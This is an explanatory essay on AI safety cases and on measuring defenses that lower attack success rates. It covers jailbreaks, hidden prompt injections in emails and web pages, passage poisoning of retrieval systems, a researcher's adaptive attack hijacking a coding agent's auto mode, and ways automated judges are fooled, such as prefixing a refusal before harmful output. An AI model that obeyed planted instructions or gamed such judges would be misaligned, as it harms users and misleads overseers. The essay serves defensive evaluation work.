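# How safety cases should treat defenses that only lower attack success rates

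## Safety cases, defenses and the inference from a lower success rate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms have written them for decades, and companies that build large AI models have started writing them too since about 2024. Safety cases for the most capable models increasingly depend on defenses, which are measures intended to stop attacks on an AI system. Most defenses only make attacks less likely to succeed or harder to carry out, and it is not obvious when that justifies releasing a system to people who will study the defense and try to get past it.

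In *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation divides the reasoning in a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that someone can show to be true or false with appropriate confidence. The regulator's example is that nuclear fuel remains an intact barrier to the release of fission products during normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence consists of the facts behind the claim, such as test results, safety calculations and operating experience. The argument explains why that evidence, gathered under those conditions, bears on the claim. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also lists objectives, such as a ceiling on risk, and scope, which includes who will have access to the system.

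Safety cases grew out of industrial accidents. A 1957 fire in a plutonium production pile at Windscale led to Britain's first Nuclear Installations Act and a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal start of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The chemical industry followed after an explosion at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974 and a disaster struck Seveso, Italy, two years later. By 1984, British regulations required manufacturers to assess their own major hazards in a written report. In 1988, 167 men died on the Piper Alpha oil platform. The first of the public inquiry's 106 recommendations was that operators should have to submit a safety case for each installation, according to *Are Safety Cases past their sell by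 date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018).

Regulators in several of these industries traditionally wrote detailed design rules and checked that companies followed them. A safety case instead makes the operator responsible for showing that the activity is safe. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, explains that only the operator knows the plant well enough to say what could go wrong. The operator therefore makes the case, and a competent, independent regulator challenges it and can forbid the activity if the case is poor. Practitioners mostly think this works, but Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, and that critics accuse safety cases of giving false assurance.

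The older industries also mostly worried about hazards without intentions, such as corrosion, which does not adapt to an operator's inspection plan. A person attacking an AI model, however, can look at the defense and change tactics. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields, and a safety case that rests on defenses against attackers has to be both.

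### Why AI developers took up safety cases

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early full account of the method for AI, sorts the available arguments by how capable the model is. The simplest argument is inability, meaning that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even if nobody restrained it. A developer who can show this has little need to worry about attacks on the defenses, because an attacker who got past them still could not use the model to cause a catastrophe. Once the model can do serious harm, the developer has to argue instead that control measures prevent that harm, or that the model reliably behaves as intended.

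That change was under way by 2025. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) cited statements from OpenAI and Anthropic that their models were close to dangerous capability thresholds, and warned that defenses might soon become "load bearing" for safe deployment. The UK AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions one alternative, which is to build up society's resilience, for example by hardening critical infrastructure against cyberattack. But a developer who wants to release a dangerous model to the public soon will probably rely on defenses.

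Google DeepMind (2025) adopted safety cases that February, allowing general release only if a corporate governance body approves the case. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that reaches a "critical capability level" (a level at which it could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation) needs a safety case before external deployment. A governance function approves the case, and the review process does not depend on the kind of outside regulator that Wilkinson thought essential.

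OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 is an example of this reasoning. *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that, given suitable tools and access, it can discover new vulnerabilities in many well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks without human guidance. OpenAI could therefore no longer use an inability argument. It described layers of defense, restricted access to the most advanced cyber capabilities, and reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It concluded that the defenses "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The announcement is not a formal safety case, and the refusal rate is one item of evidence among several, but OpenAI still uses an improved rate to support the conclusion that the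 risk is acceptable.

### Attacks

The developer of a homework tutor built on a language model might want it to give hints but refuse to give finished answers. A pupil who finds a wording that gets the finished answer anyway has found a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer meant it to refuse. If the same trick works on nearly every exercise in the book and other pupils can reuse it, it is a universal jailbreak.

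A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material a model reads and meant to make the model act against its user. For example, a user might ask an AI assistant to summarize the day's email, and one message might contain a hidden line telling the assistant to praise a brand of tea in every summary. If the summary praises the tea, the injection has worked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls this "indirect" prompt injection, and uses "direct" prompt injection for a user's own attempt to override instructions from the system or the developer.

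To find such weaknesses before outsiders do, developers engage a red team, people or programs whose job is to attack the system. The tutor's developer might pay ten teachers to spend a weekend trying to extract answers. The teachers should choose their attacks to fit the threat model, a statement of who the attackers are, what they want, what they know and how much time and money they have. The tutor's attackers might be pupils with free accounts and an hour to spare, who want tonight's answers and know nothing about how the defense works. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly classifies attackers by their goals, capabilities and knowledge. In the misuse case by Clymer and colleagues, the attacker is a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000.

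The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker gets what they wanted. If the teachers make 200 attempts on the tutor and get a finished answer in 6 of them, the ASR is 3%. Developers often publish the complement, the defender's success rate. OpenAI reported that this rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79% on indirect prompt injections with Astra. The ASR therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, roughly an eighteenfold drop, which looks much larger than a gain of three and a half percentage points.

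An ASR is always measured against a particular set of attacks. An attacker fixes a static attack before the defense exists, or without regard to it, but designs or adjusts an adaptive attack against the particular defense. OpenAI ran jailbreak tests of both kinds on Astra. One used a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had produced to break earlier GPT models. The other used attackers that could probe Astra over several turns and change strategy based on its answers.

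### Defenses

Refusal training teaches the model to turn down certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs that screen the user's input before the model answers, or the model's output before the user sees it. Prompting adds standing instructions to the model's input, such as to treat the text of an email as information and never as orders. Account bans shut out users who keep making suspicious requests. A structural defense makes a class of harmful actions impossible whatever the model outputs, for example by withholding a permission.

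Developers combine these defenses. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues uses refusal training, both sorts of classifier and account bans. It also checks users' identities to make it harder for banned users to return, pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains daily on newly found ones.

The email assistant shows how a structural defense differs from other defenses. Its developer could train a classifier to spot hidden instructions. If the classifier catches 99 in 100, an injection that tells the assistant to forward private messages to a stranger will usually fail but occasionally succeed. The developer could instead give the assistant no permission to send email. Then no injection can make it forward anything, provided the permission system works. (The tea advertisement could still get through, since the developer has only excluded sending.) The developer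 can then argue from what the assistant is able to do instead of reporting the classifier's catch rate, and the attack success rate hardly matters for that class of actions.

Refusal training, classifiers and prompting are all rate-lowering defenses. So are bans and identity checks, though much of their effect comes from making attackers spend time or money to replace lost accounts. For now, a developer who relies on such defenses has to measure them by attacking the system, counting the successes and reasoning from the count. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the main approaches for language models, from training against known attacks to external classifiers and random alteration of the input, and found none whose security could be formally analyzed or quantified.

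### The inference

That reasoning has six premises and concerns harm that starts with an attacker. OpenAI treats harm that a model might cause without a malicious user as a separate pathway, with its own tests and monitoring.

1. The measured rate is accurate. The developer has counted the attempts properly and has a sound way of deciding which ones succeeded. With the tutor this is easy, because a pupil either has the finished answer or does not. With a request for dangerous help, somebody must judge whether the reply would really have helped. Clymer and colleagues propose grading each reply from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for a reply as helpful as the undefended model would give.

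2. The attacks tested resemble, or bound, the attacks to come. "Resemble" means that the tests are a fair sample of what real attackers will try, so that the rate in testing estimates the rate in use. "Bound" means that the red team attacked at least as well as real attackers will, so that the real rate should be no worse. The two need different evidence. Clymer and colleagues rely on resemblance for the harmful requests, which should represent what misusers would ask, and on a bound for the people, who should be more competent on average than the novices in the threat model, and as well resourced.

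3. The rate can be carried over to many attempts and several layers. A test may give the chance that one attempt beats one defense. A real attacker can try again tomorrow, and may face a refusing model with classifiers around it. The developer therefore needs some way to get from the figure measured to the figure that matters. OpenAI's jailbreak tests on Astra left out the classifiers it uses in production, so they measure one layer. For repeated attempts in the multi-turn test, OpenAI used a strict count: with a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe help in all *n*.

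4. Fewer or costlier successes mean less harm. Here the argument moves from what happens in a chat window to what happens in the world. It assumes that attackers who fail will give up or achieve less, and that the successes that remain are not the very ones that do most of the damage. The quantity of interest is uplift, the added risk of harm caused by the AI system compared with its absence. Clymer and colleagues estimate it from the time that defenses cost an attacker and the time that attackers are willing to spend.

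5. The harm that remains is acceptable. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all defenses are in place, and to call it acceptable a developer needs a standard. British nuclear operators must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", a test in which the cost of further measures counts. Buhl and colleagues, in an illustrative sketch, set a numerical limit of one chance in ten million per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Google also considers how widely it will deploy the model and whether other public models offer the same capability with weaker defenses. One system could pass one of these standards and fail another.

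6. All this stays true after release. Attackers learn and share what they find, the developer changes the model, and the classifiers have to stay switched on. Clymer and colleagues make it an explicit claim of their case that the defenses will remain in place and effective for the whole deployment, and they have the developer keep red-teaming and correct rising risk within a set period, for which one month is their stand-in. Feakins and colleagues think that AI safety cases are weak on this side. In older industries the case begins with the design and runs until decommissioning, while the AI versions concentrate on the moment of release.

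Conclusion: the system, with its defenses, is safe enough to deploy in the stated setting.

The burden of proof in a safety case falls on the developer. Buhl and colleagues describe safety cases as starting from the assumption that a system is unsafe unless someone gives convincing arguments that it is safe. A developer with excellent evidence for five of the six premises and none for the sixth has therefore not yet made the case.

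## What an attack success rate measures

The first premise, that the measured rate is accurate, depends on what the testers decide to count as an attack and as a success. Different decisions give very different rates for the same defense. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that papers on jailbreaks often define the rate ambiguously and that the released code often omits the calculation, so readers can't always tell which decisions the testers made.

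### Attempts, tasks and attackers

The ten teachers who attacked the homework tutor made 200 attempts and got 6 finished answers, an ASR of 3%. Suppose they spread the attempts over 40 exercises, five attempts each, and the 6 answers came from 5 of the exercises. The ASR per exercise is then 12.5%. If 3 of the 10 teachers got at least one answer, the ASR per attacker is 30%. All three figures are correct. A school that wants to know how many answers will leak in a thousand attempts should use 3%, but if it wants to know how likely a pupil who spends an evening trying is to get one, 30% is probably a better estimate.

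Published comparisons sometimes mix these units. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a paper reporting an 89% success rate for a new jailbreak method and 31% for an older one on the same model. For the new method, the researchers had sampled 392 responses to each harmful request, picked the most promising one and checked whether it was harmful. They had sampled only one response per request for the older method. A request with a 1% chance of getting a harmful response on each try has about a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries, so the new method could have had a higher success rate without being any better per try.

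Chouldechova and colleagues then reran part of the experiment. At most settings of the model's randomness, about 20% of single responses were harmful. But the share of requests that got at least one harmful response in 49 samples rose with the randomness, because the harmful responses were spread over more requests, which an average per attempt does not show.

The ASR also depends on which requests are tested. One large jailbreak evaluation used 160 supposedly harmful prompts, including a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts under "political activities" and found only one where a helpful answer would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy. A defense that blocked only the other nine would lower the ASR but prevent very little harm.

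### Who decides that an attack succeeded

In large tests, an automated judge usually grades the responses. The judge is either a classifier trained for grading or a general chat model with a grading prompt. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four judges on the same 596 responses, which human annotators had labeled. Gao reports each judge's recall (the share of harmful responses it catches) and precision (the share of its "harmful" verdicts that the humans agree with). From these, we can calculate the ASR that each judge's verdicts would have produced.

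| Judge | Recall | ASR on the same 596 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini (chat model) | 65% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat model) | 17% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (chat model) | 6% | 3% |

The chat models were small and Gao did not tune their prompts, so a more careful setup would probably do better. Still, a developer who used the last judge could have reported an ASR of 3% where people found 45%, without adding any defense.

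Chouldechova and colleagues give the general relation. Let *a* be the true success rate, *r* the judge's recall and *f* its false-positive rate, meaning the share of harmless responses that it flags as harmful. On average,

reported ASR = *r* × *a* + *f* × (1 − *a*).

A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look more vulnerable than the other. In one example, both systems have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each, but it reports 46% for the first and 60% for the second. This happens because it mostly misses successful attacks on the first system and mostly counts failed attacks as successes on the second.

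When the true rate is low, the false positives take over. The HarmBench classifier flagged about 16% of the harmless responses in Gao's sample. At that error rate, a system with a true ASR of 1% would get a reported ASR of about 17%. Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, here 0.835, but that only brings 17% down to 14%. Precision depends on how common harmful responses are, and they made up nearly half of Gao's sample. A developer with a low rate should instead solve the equation for *a*, which gives (reported ASR − *f*) / (*r* − *f*), and measure *r* and *f* on responses like those in the test. (A well-defended model mostly gives plain refusals, which are easier to judge, so *f* would probably be well under 16%.)

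Tone also affects judges' verdicts. When Gao added a sentence of refusal before a harmful response and changed nothing else, the chat-model judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. The classifier reversed almost none, although an attack calculated from its weights flipped 21 of 30. So a defense that only trained a model to apologize before complying could score very well with a chat-model judge.

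Other errors make attacks look stronger than they are. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected human labels for 6,642 responses from open models under several kinds of attack, and found that automated judges often did little better than chance. One attack makes up to 10,000 tries per request and keeps the output that a judge rates most harmful, which gives the judge up to 10,000 chances to make a mistake. However, the researchers only labeled responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most ordinary refusals, so the result probably exaggerates how badly judges do on a whole test.

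A judge's errors can even reverse the conclusion about whether a defense works. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) studied systems that look up documents and answer from them. The attacker plants a false passage among the documents to steer the model towards a chosen wrong answer. They ran the same 100 questions with and without a defense called TrustRAG. They first counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the response. By that count, the defense stopped 20 attacks but let 20 new ones succeed, so the ASR stayed at 60%.

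The researchers then read all 40 responses that had changed. The defense had in fact stopped 16 of the 20 attacks it seemed to have stopped. Only 6 of the 20 apparent new successes were real. In the other 14, the model had mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. When a language-model judge was told to count only answers that the model endorsed, the measured ASR was 35% without the defense and 11% with it. TrustRAG had seemed useless, but by this measure it was the best defense in the comparison. Reporting only how many attacks the defense stopped would still have hidden the six real new successes.

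### Runs that fail

A model used as a grader may refuse to score harmful text, which leaves some attacks without a verdict. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) attacked an older open model, Vicuna-7B, behind seven different defenses, and their grader refused to score 240 of 8,003 responses. A second grader, from another developer, judged 167 of those 240 to be breaches. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have understated the ASR by 7 to 9 points per defense, except for the one strong defense, a guard classifier that blocked almost everything before the grader saw it. The undefended model's rate would have fallen from 74% to 66% while the guard's stayed at 3%, so the guard would have appeared to help less than it did.

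Crashes can make an attack success rate (ASR) misleading. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (Bounite and Iklassov, 2026) examines Agent Security Bench, a benchmark that runs an AI agent through 400 attack cases and records each as a success or a failure. In four runs, two models rejected the format of every message, so none of the 400 requests got through. The benchmark reported an ASR of 0% each time.

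A complete failure like that would raise suspicion, but a partial one is easier to miss. When one defense marked off the user's task with delimiters, another model rejected 64 to 71 of the 400 cases. The benchmark reported an ASR of 30.0% with the defense and 30.5% without it, which suggested that the defense made almost no difference. But on the 320 cases that reached the model in every run, the defense raised the ASR from 30.3% to 35.6%. Bounite and Iklassov recommend adding a third verdict, "inconclusive", and reporting its share next to every ASR.

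An agent can also finish a run without doing anything. A second defense, which wraps the task in a warning, cut one agent's ASR by about 26 points. But the agent stopped using its tools entirely in 59% of cases, and 76 of the 110 attacks the defense stopped were among those cases. When the agent still acted, the ASR fell from 32.8% to 11.9%, so some of the protection was real. The developer would want to report both figures in a safety case, since customers may well switch off a defense that keeps the agent from working.

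The rate can even depend on the order in which tools are listed. In the benchmark, the attackers' tools have names that begin with a capital letter, which puts them first in a sorted list. When Bounite and Iklassov sorted the list instead of reverse-sorting it, successful attacks on one agent rose from 118 to 193 out of 400.

### Which part of the system stopped the attack

A low ASR also doesn't show which component stopped the attacks. If a guardrail sits in front of a model that already refuses harmful requests, both produce refusals, and papers usually report the combined total. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, found an easy way to separate the two. When their guardrail blocks a request, it returns a fixed sentence and the model never runs, so counting that sentence gives the number of requests the guardrail blocked.

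They tested one text-reading guardrail with two open models. When the harmful request was in an image, the guardrail blocked nothing, so every refusal came from the model. When the request was disguised text, the guardrail blocked 28 to 30 of 100 requests and the model refused another 34 to 44, so 41% to 45% of the refusals came from the guardrail. In a third setup, they let the guardrail read the plain request behind the disguise. It then blocked 98 of 100 requests and accounted for 99% of the refusals, and the ASR fell to 1%. A real defender can't see the plain request, but Zhang and colleagues found that released test code often supplies it by accident.

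The split shows whether the guardrail or the model refused each request, which isn't quite the same as showing which one prevented harm, because the model might have refused the blocked requests anyway. But if a developer moves a guardrail to a more compliant model because the combined ASR was low, much of the protection may be lost, since it may have come from the old model's refusals.

### Counting zero successes

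Suppose now that the developer has fixed the unit, checked the judge and accounted for every run, and no attack succeeded. The true rate could still be above zero. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*. If the teachers had made 200 independent attempts on the tutor without success, the bound would be about 1.5%. Any higher rate would have produced at least one success in more than 95% of such tests. If the judge detects only half of the successes, the bound rises to about 3%.

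Anthropic published a result of this kind in August 2026 for Claude Code, a programming agent that can run commands on a user's computer. Auto Mode replaces most of Claude Code's requests for permission with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. A successful attack would have led to something irreversible, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in Auto Mode, an ASR of 0.00%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an ASR of 5.83% in a similar automatic review mode of OpenAI's coding agent.

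Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would put the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 0.4%. But the attempts are probably not independent, because all ten runs of a scenario use the same task and hidden instructions, and a model that ignores the instructions once will probably ignore them again. It is safer to treat each scenario as a single trial, which succeeds if any of its ten runs does. Zero successes in 72 trials gives an upper bound of about 4%, which holds however similar the ten runs are.

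Even the 72 scenarios may not be fully independent if the same people built them from the same few ideas. Bounite and Iklassov had this problem in their sorting experiment, where the 400 cases came from ten scenarios. When they counted scenarios instead of cases, the number of agents for which sorting had a statistically significant effect fell from three to two.

The test also says little about Auto Mode itself. With Auto Mode off and no other safeguards, the Claude models had an average ASR of 0.09%, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts if the average covers the same three models. The models were already resisting nearly all of these attacks, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. Other tests in the same announcement challenged it more. It missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks designed to find its weaknesses, and 11% of the dangerous commands in a study with 1,053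 paid testers. (The testers themselves, who were approving commands by hand, missed 86%, so Anthropic had a reasonable case that Auto Mode was an improvement.)

### The attack outside the sample

Less than three weeks after the announcement, the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who blogs as wunderwuzzi (2026), published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Rehberger tested Opus 5 in Auto Mode, one of the combinations that had scored 0.00%, by asking Claude Code to summarize a web page that an attacker controlled. The attacker's code ran on the computer in 60% to 80% of a small sample of runs.

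The small sample hardly matters here. Three successes in five runs, for example, would give a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 95%, and even the lower bound is far above 4%.

Neither bound was violated, because both concern the attacks that Trajectory Labs sampled. If the 72 scenarios are a fair sample of some larger collection of attacks, the bounds limit the average success rate over that collection, but not the success rate of each attack in it. The average would be 0.4% if one attack in 200 worked 80% of the time and the rest never did. A random sample of 72 would miss that attack about 70% of the time, but an attacker who knew about it would use only that attack.

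Rehberger's attack may not have belonged to the collection. The attacks in the Trajectory Labs test were optimized against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and Anthropic described them as unseen attacks for every model in the comparison. Rehberger built an attack for Opus 5 in Auto Mode and could adjust it after watching what the agent did. More runs of the original 72 scenarios would have tightened the bound but would not have made an attack like this less likely to work. Nasr and colleagues had already broken twelve published defenses in 2025 by tailoring attacks to each one.

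Anthropic replied that the behavior was working as designed, Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page*. According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the company regarded Auto Mode as a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier, and said nobody should expect a classifier to catch a determined attack built from steps that each look harmless. In the company's view, the real protection comes from isolating the agent from the rest of the computer and controlling what it can send over the network. Rehberger also recommends isolation. The original announcement had warned that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk and had advised users to review high-stakes changes themselves.

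That is a sensible position, but a safety case for Claude Code could not then rely on the 0.00% result. The test supports only the narrower claim that injections like these, which nobody had tailored to the current models or to Auto Mode, rarely succeed. If the threat model includes someone like Rehberger, the developer needs the isolation and evidence that users have it.

### How many clean trials would be enough

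Even when attackers don't adapt, testing can only establish moderately low success rates. To put a 95% upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on the success rate, a developer needs 2,995 independent trials with no successes. A bound of 1 in a million requires about 3 million. If one attack succeeds, the 1 in 1,000 bound requires about 4,740 trials. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, a bound of 1 in 1,000 requires about 42 times as many scenarios as Trajectory Labs used, and a bound of 1 in a million requires over 40,000 times as many. Automated attackers can produce that many prompts, but a million rewordings of one trick amount to far fewer than a million independent trials.

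Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, described this limit for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Software that keeps an airliner flying may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the arithmetic above, showing this with 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours of operation without a failure, which is about 340,000 years on one machine or 340 years on a thousand.

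To get around the problem, Butler and Finelli also considered having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote on the output. If the versions fail independently, each needs only a modest failure rate, which testing can establish. But independence is an assumption, and confirming it at the low failure rates required of the whole system is as infeasible as the testing the developer was trying to avoid.

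Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose an observer with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for some time without failing. Under their assumptions, the observer should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify about even odds on the next thousand, but are very weak evidence that the program would run for a billion. A stronger claim requires strong beliefs based on something else, such as the simplicity of the design or a proof, and the safety case then depends on how good those grounds are.

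An AI developer will not usually need an ASR of one in a billion, since some successful attacks do little damage. But Buhl and colleagues sketched a limit of one catastrophe in ten million years. No one could confirm such a low rate by waiting, so most of the support for it has to come from something other than counting failures.

Both of the 1993 papers also assume that the tests are a fair sample of the conditions in which the system will operate. Aircraft engineers can get reasonably close to this. But three million trials without a successful attack, all drawn from a fixed collection, would bound the success rate at 1 in a million only for attackers who choose at random from that collection, and would give no bound for someone who writes a new attack.

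## Average-case and worst-case robustness

Trajectory Labs estimated the average success rate of a collection of attacks on Claude Code, while Rehberger looked for a single attack that succeeds often. A fair sample is enough if premise 2 only requires the tests to resemble future attacks, but to bound the success rate, the developer has to know something about the best attack anyone will use.

### Definitions

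Let *s*(*a*) be the probability that an attack *a* gets past a defense. Average-case robustness concerns the expected success of attacks from a given distribution *D*:

average-case ASR = E[*s*(*a*)], where *a* is a random draw from *D*.

Worst-case robustness concerns the most successful attack in a given set *A*:

worst-case ASR = max *s*(*a*), over every *a* in *A*.

The set *A* might contain every possible input, or only the attacks that someone could find within a budget of money, time or attempts.

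Suppose a defense always stops 999 of 1,000 known attacks and never stops the last one. The average-case ASR is 0.1% if attackers choose among them at random, but the worst-case ASR is 100%. An attacker who doesn't know which attack works, but can see whether each attempt succeeded, will find it after about 500 attempts on average and 1,000 at most, and will then succeed every time. An attacker limited to 100 attempts has a 10% chance of finding it.

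Testers can estimate the average by trying a few hundred attacks from the distribution, but random sampling is a poor way to find the maximum. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing any failure, though someone deliberately searching for failures might find one quickly. That makes worst-case testing useful even without an attacker. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) mentions self-driving cars, whose makers may want to know about the worst possible situation even if nobody is trying to cause a crash.

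In practice, testers run the strongest attack they have and report how well it did. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, point out that this estimate errs in one direction, because the best possible attack is at least as good as the one the testers used. They call the gap "obscurity". In terms of success rates,

obscurity = worst-case ASR − ASR of the attacker in the test.

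A low measured attack success rate can mean that few attacks work, or that many work but the testers' method is bad at finding them. Uesato and colleagues examined one image classifier that lost almost no accuracy to attacks built against a related model, although its true accuracy under attack was zero.

### Why security assumes a strong attacker

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Security engineers still follow Kerckhoffs's principle, mostly because designs leak and a defender can't easily tell when they have. Carlini and colleagues apply it to machine learning, arguing that testers should assume the attacker has full knowledge of how the defense works.

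The defender may still keep a small secret, as long as it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers for every query meet both conditions. A fixed random number added to every output fails the second, because an attacker can work it out by comparing the output with what the model should have produced. The weights of a safety classifier are probably a poor secret too, because replacing them means retraining, and attackers learn a little about the classifier's decision boundary from every blocked or allowed message.

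Some researchers ask for less. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) requires at least that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query it.

Cryptographers go further and make a claim about every attacker in a large class. As Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, explain, formal security definitions typically range over all attackers who satisfy some computational assumption, such as all those that run in polynomial time. (An attacker's program runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length.) A typical definition says that for every such attacker *T* and key length *n*,

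Pr[*T* breaks the scheme] ≤ ε(*n*),

where ε is negligible, meaning that as *n* grows it eventually falls below 1/*n*^*c* for every constant *c*.

Cryptographers also accept probabilistic protection, since an attacker might guess the key. A single guess at a 128-bit key has about a 1 in 3.4 × 10^38 chance of being right. An attacker who tested a trillion keys a second for a year would have roughly a 1 in 10^19 chance of finding it.

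People trust these probabilities partly because the definition fixes what the attacker can see and compute. The rest of the argument usually depends on a hardness assumption, such as that nobody can factor very large numbers efficiently. The assumption could be false, but it is a single public statement that mathematicians have tried to refute for decades, and there is often a proof that anyone who broke the scheme could also refute it. The margin is also easy to widen, because adding one bit to the key doubles the work of guessing it and adds almost no work for the user.

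An attack success rate of 0.1% on a fixed set of attacks has none of this support. I think the most important difference is the source of the randomness.

The defender picks a key at random, and the attacker can't influence it. In a test on a fixed collection of attacks, the 0.1% is the chance that an attack picked at random from the collection succeeds, but a real attacker chooses which attack to use.

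A defense could also be secure because breaking it takes too much computation. Nasr and colleagues accept this argument in principle, but not for a defense that a GPU cluster can break in a day.

### Between the average and the worst case

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose a compromise for image classifiers. They choose a small tolerance ρ and count the classifier as robust on an image if random small changes to the image cause an error with probability at most ρ. With ρ = 0.1%, the defense that stops 999 of 1,000 attacks would pass. They allow this tolerance because training against the worst case makes a classifier less accurate on ordinary images, and they think a few rare changes cause most of that loss.

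This tolerance makes sense when the changes come from rain or a dirty lens, which hit the 0.1% only by chance. An attacker looks for the 0.1%, so the tolerance excludes the cases that matter most for security.

A worst-case guarantee covers only the cases in a chosen set. In robust control, the design of controllers for machines whose properties are uncertain, designers sometimes have to leave possible cases out of that set to get any solution at all, as Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) show in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*. The risk from those cases can be larger than the risk that a probabilistic design accepts openly. Similarly, an AI defense guaranteed to stop every attack of one narrow kind may leave more risk than a defense with a good success rate against many kinds.

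### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proven bound on the worst case within a stated set. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) obtained one for large image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, runs an ordinary classifier on every copy and returns the most common answer. If an attacker alters the image slightly, the vote can't change much, because the noise is far larger than the alteration and the noisy copies still look much the same.

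Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the most common answer has a probability of at least *p*_A, and every other answer has a probability of at most *p*_B. Then no alteration smaller than

*R* = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) − Φ⁻¹(*p*_B))

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. With σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 99% and *p*_B = 1%, *R* is about 1.16. An alteration of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255.

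The guarantee holds regardless of what the attacker knows or how they find the alteration, and it assumes nothing about the classifier. The certificate can be wrong because the system has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, but the defender controls the sampling and can make the chance of error as small as desired, much as in cryptography.

The guarantee does not cover alterations larger than the radius, however, and fewer images can be certified as the radius grows. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues could certify a correct answer for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, but only 12% at a radius of 3.

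### Why certificates are hard to carry over to language

Text has no direct equivalent of slightly noisy pixels, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out. Researchers instead mask or replace parts of the text at random. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, analyzed a detector that gives prompts a harmfulness score after such changes. Say that the system masks each token (a word or piece of a word) with probability β, and that an attacker changes *d* tokens of a harmful prompt. The mask hides all the attacker's changes with probability β^*d*. If the original prompt has an average score of *p*_A, the altered prompt's score is then at least

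*p*_A − (1 − β^*d*).

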